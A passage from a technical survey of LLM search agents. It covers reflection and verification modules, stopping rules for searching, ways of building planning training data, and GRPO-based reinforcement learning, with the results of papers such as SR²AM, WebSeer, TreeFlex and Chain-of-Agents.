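The simplest way to add critique to an existing agent is to review its work after it finishes. *Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that hands subtasks to a web agent and a file agent. A reflection module reads a summary of all the actions and results, then rates the attempt on its sources, reasoning, understanding of the question, use of tools and efficiency. If the module finds a problem, the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of times, with the ratings and a note on where it went wrong.

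Fang and colleagues kept the same 8-billion-parameter agent and changed the model that did the reviewing. GAIA accuracy was as follows:

| Reviewer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| The agent's own model (8 billion parameters) | 28.5% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 31.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.7% |

On GAIA's 165 questions, self-review added only two or three correct answers, while a stronger reviewer added several more. Fang and colleagues had not trained the small model to reflect, and they suggest doing so.

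The agent can also make several attempts and have the module choose the best one, a method called *voting*. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, voting raised accuracy from 57.6% for a single attempt to 63.6%. At least one of three attempts was correct on 70.9% of the questions, so a perfect judge would have raised accuracy by about twice as much. For the 8-billion-parameter model, voting raised accuracy from 32.7% to 34.5% on the full set but lowered it from 43.7% to 41.1% on the 103 questions that need only text. A weak judge can pick a wrong attempt even when another attempt is correct.

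### Training reflection into one model

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSeer*, train a 14-billion-parameter model to check and revise its answers during a run. They built their examples by having a single model play two roles, with different prompts:

1. The *reasoner* searches the web and proposes an answer.
2. The *verifier* uses the same tools to check the answer and declares it correct or incorrect.
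3. The researchers compare this verdict with the known answer and keep it only if it is right. Otherwise the verifier tries again, up to a limit.
4. If the verdict is "incorrect", the reasoner reads the verifier's work and tries again.
5. The run becomes a training example once the reasoner gives the correct answer and the verifier confirms it.

The examples therefore contain mistakes followed by accurate criticism and successful corrections. Training only on runs that went well from the start would provide few such sequences.

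In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model can submit up to 20 answers per question. After each submission it reads whether the answer was correct and, if not, how closely its words matched the correct one. The main part of the reward is

$$R = r\,\alpha^{T},$$

where $r$ is the score of the answer, between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the number of submissions. The discount $\alpha$ is at most 1. If it were 0.9, a correct first answer would earn 0.9 and a correct third answer about 0.73, so the model would benefit from checking an answer before submitting it. A separate penalty discourages very long outputs.

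The next table shows accuracy and the average number of tool calls at each stage when the model searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions.

| Training | HotpotQA | Tool calls | SimpleQA | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 3.6 | 65.4% | 3.8 |
| Imitation | 68.8% | 13.4 | 76.2% | 10.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with one submission | 67.3% | 7.4 | 76.0% | 6.2 |
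| Imitation, then reinforcement with repeated submissions | 70.9% | 7.9 | 78.9% | 8.6 |

Allowing repeated submissions during training raised the score by 3.6 points on HotpotQA and 2.9 on SimpleQA, or about 19 and 15 questions out of 512. The two reinforcement-trained models made nearly the same number of tool calls on HotpotQA, so extra searching is unlikely to explain the difference there. At test time the model could submit only one answer and received no feedback, so it had learned something useful in training. On the open web it scored 72.3% on HotpotQA and 90.0% on SimpleQA, compared with 67.9% and 85.7% for the untrained model with web search.

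Imitation made the model search more than it needed to, and reinforcement learning reduced the excess. Before training, the model typically made about three tool calls per HotpotQA question. After imitation, ten calls was most common and some runs reached 50. After reinforcement learning, most runs made five to eight. The method did not suit smaller models, since imitation lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on both question sets and reinforcement learning made them unstable.

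### A reviewer that chooses where to search

WebSeer keeps the critique and everything it criticises in one growing record. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the work as a tree. Each node is a saved point in the search with a short summary, called a card. One language model plays two roles. In the *Reflection* role, it reads the question and all the cards, picks a node to continue from and writes an instruction. In the *Execution* role, it sees only the cards on the path to that node and searches until it saves a new node or proposes an answer. Reflection then approves the answer, which ends the search, or sends the work back to any node in the tree.

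Reflection here acts as both configurator and critic. It reviews results, selects the next step and checks whether the evidence is enough. It can return to a dismissed candidate without filling the context with everything the agent has read since. Because it works from summaries, it cannot detect a detail that Execution misread or left out of a card.

Li and colleagues trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model and tested each eight times on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, with a context limit of about 32,000 tokens. TreeFlex answered 48.8% correctly, compared with 41.5% for a plain loop and 42.8% for FoldAgent, which works on subtasks in temporary branches and keeps only a report from each. A plain loop with a 254,000-token limit reached only 42.7%, so TreeFlex's advantage does not come simply from saving space. Its lead over the 32,000-token loop was small on questions that a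 plain loop had nearly always solved in a separate set of runs (92.7% against 90.5%). The lead was larger on questions the plain loop had solved only sometimes (42.0% against 28.5%) or never (13.4% against 3.9%).

TreeFlex also used far more tokens and searches than the plain loop. It generated about 5,700 tokens and made 30.4 searches and document reads per run, compared with about 800 tokens and 5.4 searches and reads for the plain loop. To test whether the plain loop could match TreeFlex, Li and colleagues ran it five times on each question and took the most common answer. This took 27.0 searches and reads per question and scored 44.0%, 4.8 points below one run of TreeFlex.

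The researchers compared complete systems with different prompts and tools, and trained each version once. They did not test TreeFlex without the approval step, so we cannot separate the value of reviewing answers from the value of returning to earlier nodes. Giving Reflection's few tokens more weight in training helped slightly in one setting and lowered accuracy in another.

### The Odobeccus question

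More checking can also waste a run. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, includes a question about the French equivalent of the Gaulish name "Odobeccus". The expected answer is "Sent-du-Bec", meaning someone with bad breath. The larger SR²AM's first search returned a snippet from a crossword site with the answer "Sent du Bec".

Before its first search, the model planned to check its answer against etymology databases. When it saw the snippet, it noted that the phrase might be an artefact of the crossword, and searched for the phrase and the name together without success. It then tried to open a PDF containing the clue, looked for discussions on Reddit, wrote Python code to download the PDF and ran several more searches on Gaulish names, but kept finding the same snippet. After 73 messages, more than 60 of them on verification, it answered "Sent du bec". The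 grader marked this wrong because the hyphens were missing, and the model failed all three of its attempts at the question.

Before reinforcement learning, the same model ran one more search after finding the snippet and gave the hyphenated answer in 13 messages. The model trained on ordinary reasoning took 11 messages. Both models were right on all three attempts.

The printed run doesn't show that the long check caused the missing hyphens, since the snippet had none either. The case is therefore better evidence that checking can waste effort than that it can make an answer less accurate. One more search was reasonable because there was reason to doubt the source, which gave the length as six letters when the phrase has nine. The mistake was to continue after several different searches had failed and no rival answer had appeared.

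Deng and colleagues attribute the problem to how the configurator decides when to skip planning, which reinforcement learning barely changed, and leave a better stopping criterion to future work. The reward probably contributed too. It does not penalize turns or tokens, so an extra check doesn't lower the reward unless the run hits a limit, and a planned check had earned the model a point on the crocodile question.

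### What a stopping rule has to weigh

On every turn, a search agent either sends another query or stops, and *DRNOISE* (2026) models research as a series of these choices within a limited number of searches. Russell and Wefald's idea of valuing a computation applies here as well. Let $p_a(h)$ be the probability that answer $a$ is correct given the record $h$. An agent that has to answer now should give the most probable answer. If $h'$ is the record after one more search and $c$ is the cost of that search, the search is worth

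$$\Delta(h) = \mathbb{E}_{h'}\Big[\max_a p_a(h')\Big] - \max_a p_a(h) - c.$$

The average is over everything the search might return. If the same answer would stay the most probable whatever came back, its probability might rise or fall, but on average it must equal its present value. The first two terms then cancel, and the search is worth $-c$. A search is therefore useful only if it could change the answer.

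In an invented example, an agent's candidate answer is 80% likely to be right. A search might find a refutation, which would lower that to 5% and make another answer 90% likely. If the search finds none, the agent keeps its candidate. Searching therefore raises the chance of a correct answer by $0.85q$, where $q$ is the chance of finding the refutation. The gain is 8.5 points when $q$ is 10% and less than one point when $q$ is 1%. If the time and compute a search uses are worth two points of accuracy, the agent should stop once $q$ falls below about 2.4%. In the Odobeccus run, each failed search should have lowered the model's estimate of $q$.

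This rule looks only one search ahead, so it can stop the agent too early. An agent might need one page to learn a name and a second to learn what the name refers to, and the first page alone might not change the answer. An empty result is also weak evidence if the query was poor. *DRNOISE*, which tests agents on misleading evidence, distinguishes between a refutation existing and the agent finding and using it before answering.

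The formula also leaves out the option to abstain. If a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-w$, the agent should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds $w/(1+w)$. With $w = 3$, the threshold is 75%. A search that only raises the agent's confidence in a candidate answer can be worthwhile, because it can lift that answer above the threshold. Many benchmarks score an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so they favor guessing over saying "I don't know".

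### Stopping too late and too early

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured how additional searching affects answers. Half of their 1,188 questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", have no answer, and the right response is to abstain or point out the problem. Averaged over nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini stopped improving at about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse as the search limit rose.

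They measure cost as *tokens per correctness*, the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number correct}}.$$

For each question $q$, the model writes $g_q$ tokens, reads $x_q$ tokens and makes $s_q$ searches. The weights reflect typical prices. A response with 400 written tokens, 4,000 read tokens and two searches costs 2,400. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its cost per correct response almost tripled, from 517 to 1,492, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point.

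An agent may search too long because it misjudges its results, or because it judges them correctly and ignores its own judgment. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this by deliberately breaking the search tool. Their agents answered HotpotQA questions with at most eight actions, and in some runs every search result was an unrelated paragraph. Every agent whose judgments they recorded called 97% to 100% of the broken tool's results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right, because it often knew the answer already.

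Telling the agents more did not solve the problem of when to stop. Smaller models told about the eight-action limit answered on the last action. When the limit doubled, they answered on the sixteenth, roughly doubling their searches without getting more right. Most agents followed a written stopping rule only partly or not at all. The reliable fix was for the harness to enforce the rule, forcing an agent to answer after it had judged five results in a row useless. Averaged over conditions with working, failing and recovering tools, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5, which already based its stopping partly on the evidence, gained less, from 63.2% to 65.3% on 100 questions.

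This result suggests a limit on SR²AM's approach, which makes the configurator part of the model's own reasoning. A configurator can detect that its search has stalled and still search again. A counter in the harness works even if the model doesn't act on its judgment, but that judgment still has to be right. Irrelevant paragraphs are easier to recognise than the half-relevant pages that web searches often return. A limit of five also suits a budget of eight actions better than a budget of a hundred turns.

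Stopping too early is also common. *DoGBench* (2026) cites SeekBench, a study in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. It also cites CaRT, which showed that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for a decisive fact. An agent that does this will stop too early on hard questions and too late on easy ones.

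*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a training method that corrects agents for searching too long and for stopping too early. The method scores how useful each search result is, and if the score stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, it inserts an instruction to stop. If the agent tries to stop while recent results are still useful and the evidence does not yet support the correct answer strongly enough, the method inserts an instruction to search once more. The model makes all other stopping decisions itself. The check for stopping too early uses the correct answer, which isn't available when the agent is working for a user, so the method also has variants that don't use it.

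## Building training examples that show when to plan

A model has to make some planning decisions before reinforcement learning can improve them. Paglieri and colleagues found that without an imitation stage, a small model that could plan did worse than one that never planned. SR²AM also starts with imitation. Deng and colleagues say a model could learn the separate parts from scratch, but they use examples to speed this up. According to the project's website, *SR2AM*, the examples teach the model when to plan, how deeply to plan and how to act after each decision.

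Ordinary trajectories are a poor source of these examples because they don't mark where the agent chose to plan or not to. On turn 2 of the Ring-Road run, the agent stopped looking for companies founded in 2016 and searched for the person who discovered the vulnerability. Without the plan from turn 1, a reader couldn't tell whether the agent had changed its mind or was carrying out a planned step. A model trained on such a record would learn the query but not the decision behind it. Some records also lack the agent's reasoning. When Deng and colleagues collected ordinary runs from OpenAI's o4-mini for a comparison, they got only its actions.

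### Recording a teacher that calls modules

For the smaller SR²AM, Deng and colleagues made the teacher's decisions visible by splitting its work into modules, each with its own prompt. The teacher, o4-mini, acts as the configurator and can call four modules in the same way as it calls a search engine. They interpret the user's intent, write or update a plan, critique the work so far, and summarise the latest result. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

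1. The configurator reads the record and calls modules, as many times as it needs, before choosing an action.
2. It searches, opens a page, runs code or answers. Unless it has answered, the result joins the record and a new turn begins, up to a limit of 30.
3. A language model compares the answer with the known one. If the answer is wrong, the teacher starts again, with at most three retries.
4. The researchers keep the run only if the answer is correct and the run contains more than three calls, counting modules and tools together.
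5. They write the run out as one text, with each module's output placed between passages of the configurator's reasoning.

SR²AM then learns to write the whole text itself, so a set of separately prompted modules becomes one model's reasoning.

The researchers drew 6,400 questions from a pool of about 441,000 on mathematics, science, tables and web research. They sampled each field in proportion to the square root of its size, so a field with nine times as many questions in the pool had three times as many in the sample. After filtering, 4,845 examples remained, averaging about 4,300 tokens each.

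Retries keep hard questions in the set. If the teacher has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, three attempts raise the chance of a usable run to 78%. Retries also let in lucky runs, where planning may have had little to do with the answer. The minimum length filter removes runs in which the teacher answered quickly, so the set has few examples of a configurator correctly deciding that a question needs no plan.

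The teacher's prompt has a larger effect. It sets out "the method and order in which you should call the tools". The configurator must first call the intent module, then the planner, then the reflection module, and then the planner again if the critique found significant problems. After that, it searches, opens a page or runs code, and then calls the summary module. Deng and colleagues describe the configurator as free to call modules as it likes, but a teacher that follows this prompt plans at the start of every question and critiques the plan straight away, even when the question doesn't call for either. A model that imitates these steps learns to follow a fixed workflow out of habit. The teacher did decide for itself whether a critique justified a new plan, whether to plan again after a result, which tool to use and when to answer.

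For web questions, the researchers dropped the intent and summary modules and had GPT-4.1 add detail to the configurator's reasoning before each action. This improved performance, but it means the reasons in the examples may not be the ones that led o4-mini to its decisions.

Deng and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B in the same way. It did only modestly better than the 8-billion-parameter version, though it had 300 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 400. They concluded that the training examples were probably the main limit, and built the larger SR²AM's examples differently.

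### Adding plans to finished runs

For the larger model, the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered each question in a plain loop without modules, with up to 100 turns and five retries. Deng and colleagues kept the correct runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 then acted as annotator, reading each full run and labelling every step in a single pass. If the agent was following an earlier plan without changing it, the annotator left the plan for that step empty. Otherwise it wrote a plan that did not contradict the agent's actions or reveal later results. The plan could use placeholders for those results and describe what to do in different cases.

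The researchers attached each plan to the end of the teacher's own reasoning for that step. They started with 12,800 questions, including the 6,400 used for the smaller model, and ended with 10,787 examples. That is 84% of the questions, compared with 76% for the smaller model, probably because the teacher was stronger and had more retries.

This teacher was not prompted on when to plan, so the examples follow its natural reasoning more closely. However, the annotator marks each step only as "plan" or "no plan", while the configurator in the formula can request a new plan, continue the old one or skip planning. Training therefore doesn't distinguish the last two options. In the electron problem, for example, the trained model wrote "None" before a web search that its plan hadn't included, and again before rerunning a failed script.

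### What labels added afterwards can teach

The annotator knows how the run ends, and the agent never does. In notation adapted from Deng and colleagues, the annotator draws the plan for step $t$ from

$$\hat{c}_t \sim q(\cdot \mid h_{\text{end}}, \hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_{t-1}),$$

where $h_{\text{end}}$ is the record of the complete run, including everything that happened after step $t$, and the other terms are the plans the annotator has already written. The agent has only its history $h_t$ and the reasoning $z_t$ that it has just written.

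Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the label from what it can see. With enough examples, its probability of planning approaches

$$\kappa(\text{plan} \mid h_t, z_t) = P(\hat{u}_t = 1 \mid h_t, z_t, \text{run kept}),$$

where $\hat{u}_t$ is 1 if the annotator wrote a plan at that step and 0 if it did not. Suppose that a search has returned nothing useful, and that in 70 of 100 similar cases the annotator wrote a new plan. The model will learn to plan about 70% of the time in that position. If only later events distinguished the 70 cases from the other 30, it can't learn which was which.

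This handicap is limited because the annotator mostly has to judge whether the agent changed its plan at the current step, and the teacher's reasoning usually shows whether it did. The examples can therefore teach a model to notice when it is changing its plan and to write the new plan in a standard form.

Labels that record when the teacher replanned don't show whether replanning was a good idea. The planning advantage compares the expected result of a new plan with that of the old one, and a finished run shows only one of the two. If the teacher replanned and then succeeded, the annotator marks "plan" even if the old plan would have led to the answer sooner. If the teacher kept to a bad plan for ten turns before it found the answer by luck, all ten steps count as "no plan". Keeping only runs that reach the correct answer doesn't solve this, because those runs can still contain many bad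 decisions.

Seeing how a run ends can also affect the annotator's plans in ways its rules don't prevent. If a website is about to block the agent, the annotator could add a fallback without mentioning the block. The training examples would then contain fallbacks where the agent needed them, but nothing in the agent's history would show why. A model trained on these examples could learn to write more fallbacks without learning to predict which ones it will need.

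### The same teacher, with and without the structure

Deng and colleagues tested the module-based method against examples of ordinary reasoning. They made the ordinary examples by following an earlier search agent, WebSailor, collecting o4-mini's actions and having GPT-4.1 fill in the missing reasoning one step at a time. They then trained Qwen3-8B on between 800 and 3,200 examples of each kind, keeping all other settings the same. They tested it on 300 new questions of the same types and averaged the results over six runs.

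The structured examples did better at every size. They led by 1.2 to 3.5 points in Pass@1 (the share of questions answered correctly in a single attempt) and by 1.5 to 3.4 points in Pass@3 (the share answered correctly at least once in three attempts). The smallest Pass@1 lead is about four questions out of 300 and could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain a lead at every size.

Deng and colleagues attribute the lead to the structure because o4-mini was the teacher in both cases, but the two sets also differ in who wrote the reasoning and when. In the structured set, o4-mini wrote its plans and critiques before acting on them, while in the ordinary set GPT-4.1 wrote reasoning to fit actions that o4-mini had already taken. A model may learn more from reasoning that produced an action than from reasoning written afterward to explain it, even if neither kind includes a configurator.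 The test is therefore stronger evidence for the whole method of building examples than for the division into parts.

Changing the teacher made a much larger difference. When Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, replaced o4-mini in the module-based method, the trained model improved further, especially with more data. Pass@1 was 60.9% with 1,600 examples and 72.9% with 3,200. Deng and colleagues conclude that the structure helps more as the amount of data and the quality of the teacher increase. But they had no ordinary examples from Qwen3-Coder for comparison, so the stronger teacher might have helped a model trained on ordinary examples just as much. The smaller SR²AM they released learned from o4-mini, not Qwen3-Coder.

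### Condensing a team of agents into one model

An older way to get examples with visible decisions is to record a system whose developers have already divided the work. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded OAgents, an open-source framework in which several agents with different roles work on one task. For each step they saved the state of the reasoning, the active agent and its output, then joined the steps into a single text. A model trained on these texts, which they call an Agent Foundation Model (AFM), switches by itself between roles that include planning, reflection, verification, searching, opening pages and writing code.

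The recorded runs went through four stages of selection:

1. The researchers removed runs with fewer than five interactions.
2. They removed runs with wrong answers, redundant tool inputs or disregarded instructions.
3. They reduced the number of runs that contained no reflection.
4. They increased the number of runs in which a checking agent first gave an answer a low credibility score and the system then reached the right answer by reasoning again.

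This left 16,433 runs, of which 8,826 came from two standard sets of factual questions and 7,607 from harder web-research tasks. The web-research runs averaged 7.3 agent calls.

Stages 3 and 4 change how often the trained model reflects. Suppose that 30 of every 100 recorded runs contain reflection. If the researchers discard half of the other 70, the share rises to 30 out of 65, or 46%. The model will then tend to reflect more often than the system it imitates, so the choice of runs partly determines how the configurator behaves. SR²AM's minimum-length filter has a similar effect on planning.

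Training then minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t \notin O} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}, q),$$

where $q$ is the question, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $O$ is the set of tokens that came from tools. The model learns to predict its own text but not the search results. Every token it writes has equal weight, so the few that activate the planner count no more than the same number of tokens in a search query. Decisions about when to plan make up a tiny part of what the model is training to get right.

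*Chain-of-Agents* reports these scores, in percent, for a 32-billion-parameter model. The GAIA scores cover the 103 text-only questions, and the last column covers a 500-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam.

| System | GAIA | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 6.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| AFM after imitation | 50.5 | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| AFM after reinforcement learning | 55.3 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
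| OAgents running on GPT-4.1 | 58.3 | 13.7 | 20.2 |

Most of the gain came with imitation, but some of it is due to web access, since the untrained model in the first row had no tools. Reinforcement learning added about five correct answers on GAIA. AFM scored close to the team of agents it learned from, and on ten GAIA questions it used 84.6% fewer tokens.

After imitation training alone, AFM also beat three other agents built on the same base model, which scored between 35.0% and 46.6% on GAIA. Li and colleagues attribute this to the multi-agent runs. But each agent had its own training set, and the researchers didn't train a model on plain-loop runs of the same questions, so the advantage could come from the choice of questions or the filtering.

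The scores may also depend heavily on the test set-up. When Deng and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter AFM for web tasks, it scored 22.6% on GAIA and 1.2% on BrowseComp, while *Chain-of-Agents* reports 40.8% and 5.8%. The two groups used different models as graders, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

AFM inherits its workflow's ordering rules, much as the smaller SR²AM inherits those in its teacher's prompt. The larger SR²AM differs more from AFM because its examples keep all of the teacher's free reasoning.

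### Random plans that encourage longer searches

Examples can also use plans to change what an agent does without teaching it to write any. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning often answered after too few searches and rarely opened a page. If all of a model's own attempts are short, nothing in its training shows it that a longer search would have succeeded. The researchers therefore built examples of longer and more varied searches for the model to imitate first:

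1. A program picks a plan length between three and eight steps. The first step is always a search, and each later step is a search or a page visit with equal probability. The plan does not depend on the question.
2. Qwen3-32B works on the question with this plan in its prompt. The program begins each of its thoughts with a hint about the next planned step, for example that one of the links may be worth inspecting.
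3. The model makes 16 attempts per question under random plans, and the researchers keep those with a correct answer and valid formatting.
4. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrites the thoughts more briefly and naturally, without changing the actions.

The hints were necessary because Qwen3-32B usually ignored the plan by itself:

| What the prompt contained | Searches per run | Page visits per run | Runs that followed the plan |
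|---|---|---|---|
| Question and tools | 1.35 | 0.05 | – |
| The same, with a plan | 1.48 | 0.57 | 28.3% |
| The same, with a plan and hints | 2.72 | 1.64 | 77.0% |

The model in training never sees the plan, only the resulting run, so it becomes a plain-loop agent with a habit of searching further. Since the plans are random, they contain no information about when a page visit is useful. The selection of correct runs adds some. Suppose that a question requires opening a page, and that a run succeeds 50% of the time if its plan includes a page visit and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Three-quarters of random three-step plans include one. Among the successful runs, the share is

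$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.5}{0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.2} \approx 88\%.$$

The remaining examples therefore tend to have plans that suited their questions. Paglieri and colleagues could have gained a similar benefit from their random planning intervals by keeping only the successful games. Trying many plans on one question also comes closer to measuring a plan's value than labelling a single finished run does, though Zeng and colleagues use the attempts only to filter examples.

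After reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.580 over seven sets of questions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. SimpleDeepSearcher, which relies on carefully chosen training questions, scored 0.547, and Search-R1 scored 0.512. A model that started from the same synthetic examples but had further rounds of imitation instead of reinforcement learning scored 0.464, so the examples were useful mainly as a starting point.

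Removing the hints lowered the average score from 0.650 to 0.609 on questions that need several facts, and the score from 0.474 to 0.411 on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about navigating websites. It raised the score on GPQA's science questions from 0.475 to 0.511, perhaps because extra searching helps less there. Rewriting the thoughts made almost no difference. Making the model's choices less random during reinforcement learning lowered the multi-fact average and the WebWalkerQA score more than removing the hints did, to 0.592 and 0.375. The examples widen the range of searches that the model tries, which helps little if later training narrows it again.

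Zeng and colleagues also found that scores rose with the number of tool calls, but their agents could take only eight turns and tended to stop too early. Training examples that encourage longer searches suit such agents, but would probably harm a model like the larger SR²AM, which spent more than 60 messages checking the name "Odobeccus".

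## Refining planning decisions with reinforcement learning

A model trained only by imitation plans when its teacher would have planned, whether or not planning helps. Reinforcement learning can improve on this, but only where better planning leads to a higher reward.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

SR²AM learns through *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model attempts each question eight times, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. Its *advantage* is

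$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the eight rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ. Training makes the text the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, compares each attempt with a prediction from a second network, the critic. As Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the critic is typically as large as the model being trained. GRPO saves the memory a critic would need by comparing each attempt with the group average instead, but an average of a few attempts is noisy.

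Let $\rho_{it}$ be the current probability of token $t$ in attempt $i$, divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. With $G$ attempts, and $n_i$ tokens written by the model in attempt $i$, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(\rho_{it}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{it})\,A_i\big).$$

For SR²AM, the clip function keeps $\rho_{it}$ between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a token from a good attempt has become 28% more likely, or one from a bad attempt 20% less likely, moving its probability further in that direction doesn't improve the objective. Search results and other tool output are left out of the calculation because the model didn't write them.

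Dividing by $n_i$ gives every attempt the same total weight, regardless of length. Each token in a successful 3,000-token attempt is therefore reinforced twice as strongly as each token in a successful 6,000-token attempt. Failures are weighted the same way, so a long failure lowers the probability of each of its tokens only slightly.

### SR²AM's reward

A language model judges whether SR²AM's final answer is correct. Two further checks test whether the whole run is correctly formatted and whether a program can extract the answer. Deng and colleagues combine the three results into five reward levels, which they chose once and never tuned. The last two columns of the table apply these levels to an invented group of eight attempts with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, which have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.435.

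| Answer | Format | Reward | Attempts in the example | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | 1 | 3 | +1.09 |
| Correct | Invalid | 0.8 | 1 | +0.63 |
| Wrong | Valid | 0.2 | 2 | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Invalid, but the answer is extractable | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| Wrong | Invalid, and the answer is not extractable | 0 | 2 | −1.21 |

All three full successes get +1.09, even if one planned once and wrote 2,000 tokens while another planned on thirty turns and wrote 9,000. The reward has no term for plans, turns or tokens, so it does not favour planning less. A²FM, by contrast, reduces the reward for using tools or long reasoning on easy questions, and Paglieri and colleagues tried a direct penalty on planning.

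Dividing by the standard deviation can also greatly amplify small differences in reward. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but two earn 0.2 for valid format while the other six earn nothing. Those two attempts get an advantage of +1.73, more than a correct answer got in the first example. If all eight answers are correct and one attempt has a formatting error, that attempt gets −2.65. On questions that the model always fails or always solves, it therefore learns only about format. This probably helps keep its plans in the required structure, but it doesn't teach the model whether a plan was worth writing.

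### Choosing questions of middling difficulty

For rewards that are simply right or wrong, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the strength of the update from one question is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $k$ of the $G$ attempts are correct. The update pushes the model towards its correct attempts and away from its incorrect ones. With eight attempts, its strength is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is correct, and zero when none or all are.

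If the model has a probability $p$ of solving a question, its eight attempts all succeed or all fail with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is under 1% for a question the model solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that in 44% of groups of eight, the attempts would all succeed or all fail, and so provide no signal. SR²AM uses five reward levels, so such a group can still affect the model's formatting.

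To avoid wasting attempts, Deng and colleagues tested the questions before training on them. The smaller model tried each question outside web research up to 16 times, and they kept those it answered correctly 1 to 15 times. For the larger model, which was stronger at this stage, they kept questions it solved in one to six of eight tries. They often needed fewer tries than the maximum, because a single success shows that the model can solve the question.

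Questions that are hard at the start may become easy during training, so after 160 steps the researchers used the partly trained larger model to choose questions for the last 40. They also tried discarding uninformative groups during training, as the DAPO method does, but saw no improvement.

Web questions went through a different filter, because running a full search agent many times on each is expensive. Deng and colleagues had a large language model without tools answer each question 32 times, and kept the question if fewer than 30% of the answers were right. This filter removes questions that a model can answer from memory, but keeps any that the search agent could never solve. All eight training attempts at such a question fail, and only their format can differ. Web questions made up about 37% of the larger model's training pool, so the training signal for web planning may have been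 weaker than that share suggests.

### What training changed in the larger model

Most of the larger model's turns had a one-step plan both before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives the full breakdown, with the middle row calculated from the shares Deng and colleagues report.

| Plan on a turn | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| One step | 79.1% | 71.5% |
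| Two or more steps | 5.3% | 14.9% |

Over the same training, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 72.8%, and average reasoning tokens rose 10%, from 4,925 to 5,414. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model learned to plan further ahead instead of more often. The average plan became 22.8% longer, but most plans still covered a single step (about 94% before training and 83% afterwards).

The trained configurator therefore still plans on about 86% of turns. In a run of 20 turns, it would skip planning on about three, write a one-step plan on about fourteen and look further ahead on about three. Some one-step plans only describe the agent's next action, such as giving its final answer. Reinforcement learning made skipping slightly rarer, although one might expect a configurator to skip routine turns like these.

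Much of this follows from rewarding correctness, which discourages planning only where planning causes failures. If skipping a plan on a routine turn does not change the answer, skips will be about as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, and training will not make them more frequent.

Even that pressure was weak for the larger model. Excessive planning causes failure most directly by making a run hit its length limit. For models of this size, however, Deng and colleagues removed attempts that had been cut off at a limit from training, because learning from such malformed failures can ruin a model's formatting. This precaution is reasonable, but it meant that runs cut off because of too much planning had no effect on training. The lack of a penalty may also help to explain the larger model's long check of the name "Odobeccus".

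Plans may have become longer because longer plans improved accuracy, but the counts can't separate that effect from other possible causes of the improvement, such as better search queries. Both versions of SR²AM were still improving when training stopped, so their planning might have changed further.

### The smaller model against ordinary reasoning

Deng and colleagues also trained two models with 8 billion parameters for 400 steps each. One was the smaller SR²AM. The other was Qwen3-8B, the model they had built it from, which reasoned freely before each tool call. Every 100 steps, they tested both on 30 questions from each of 11 benchmarks, with three attempts per question.

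| | SR²AM-v0.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at step 400 | 56.2% | 47.6% |
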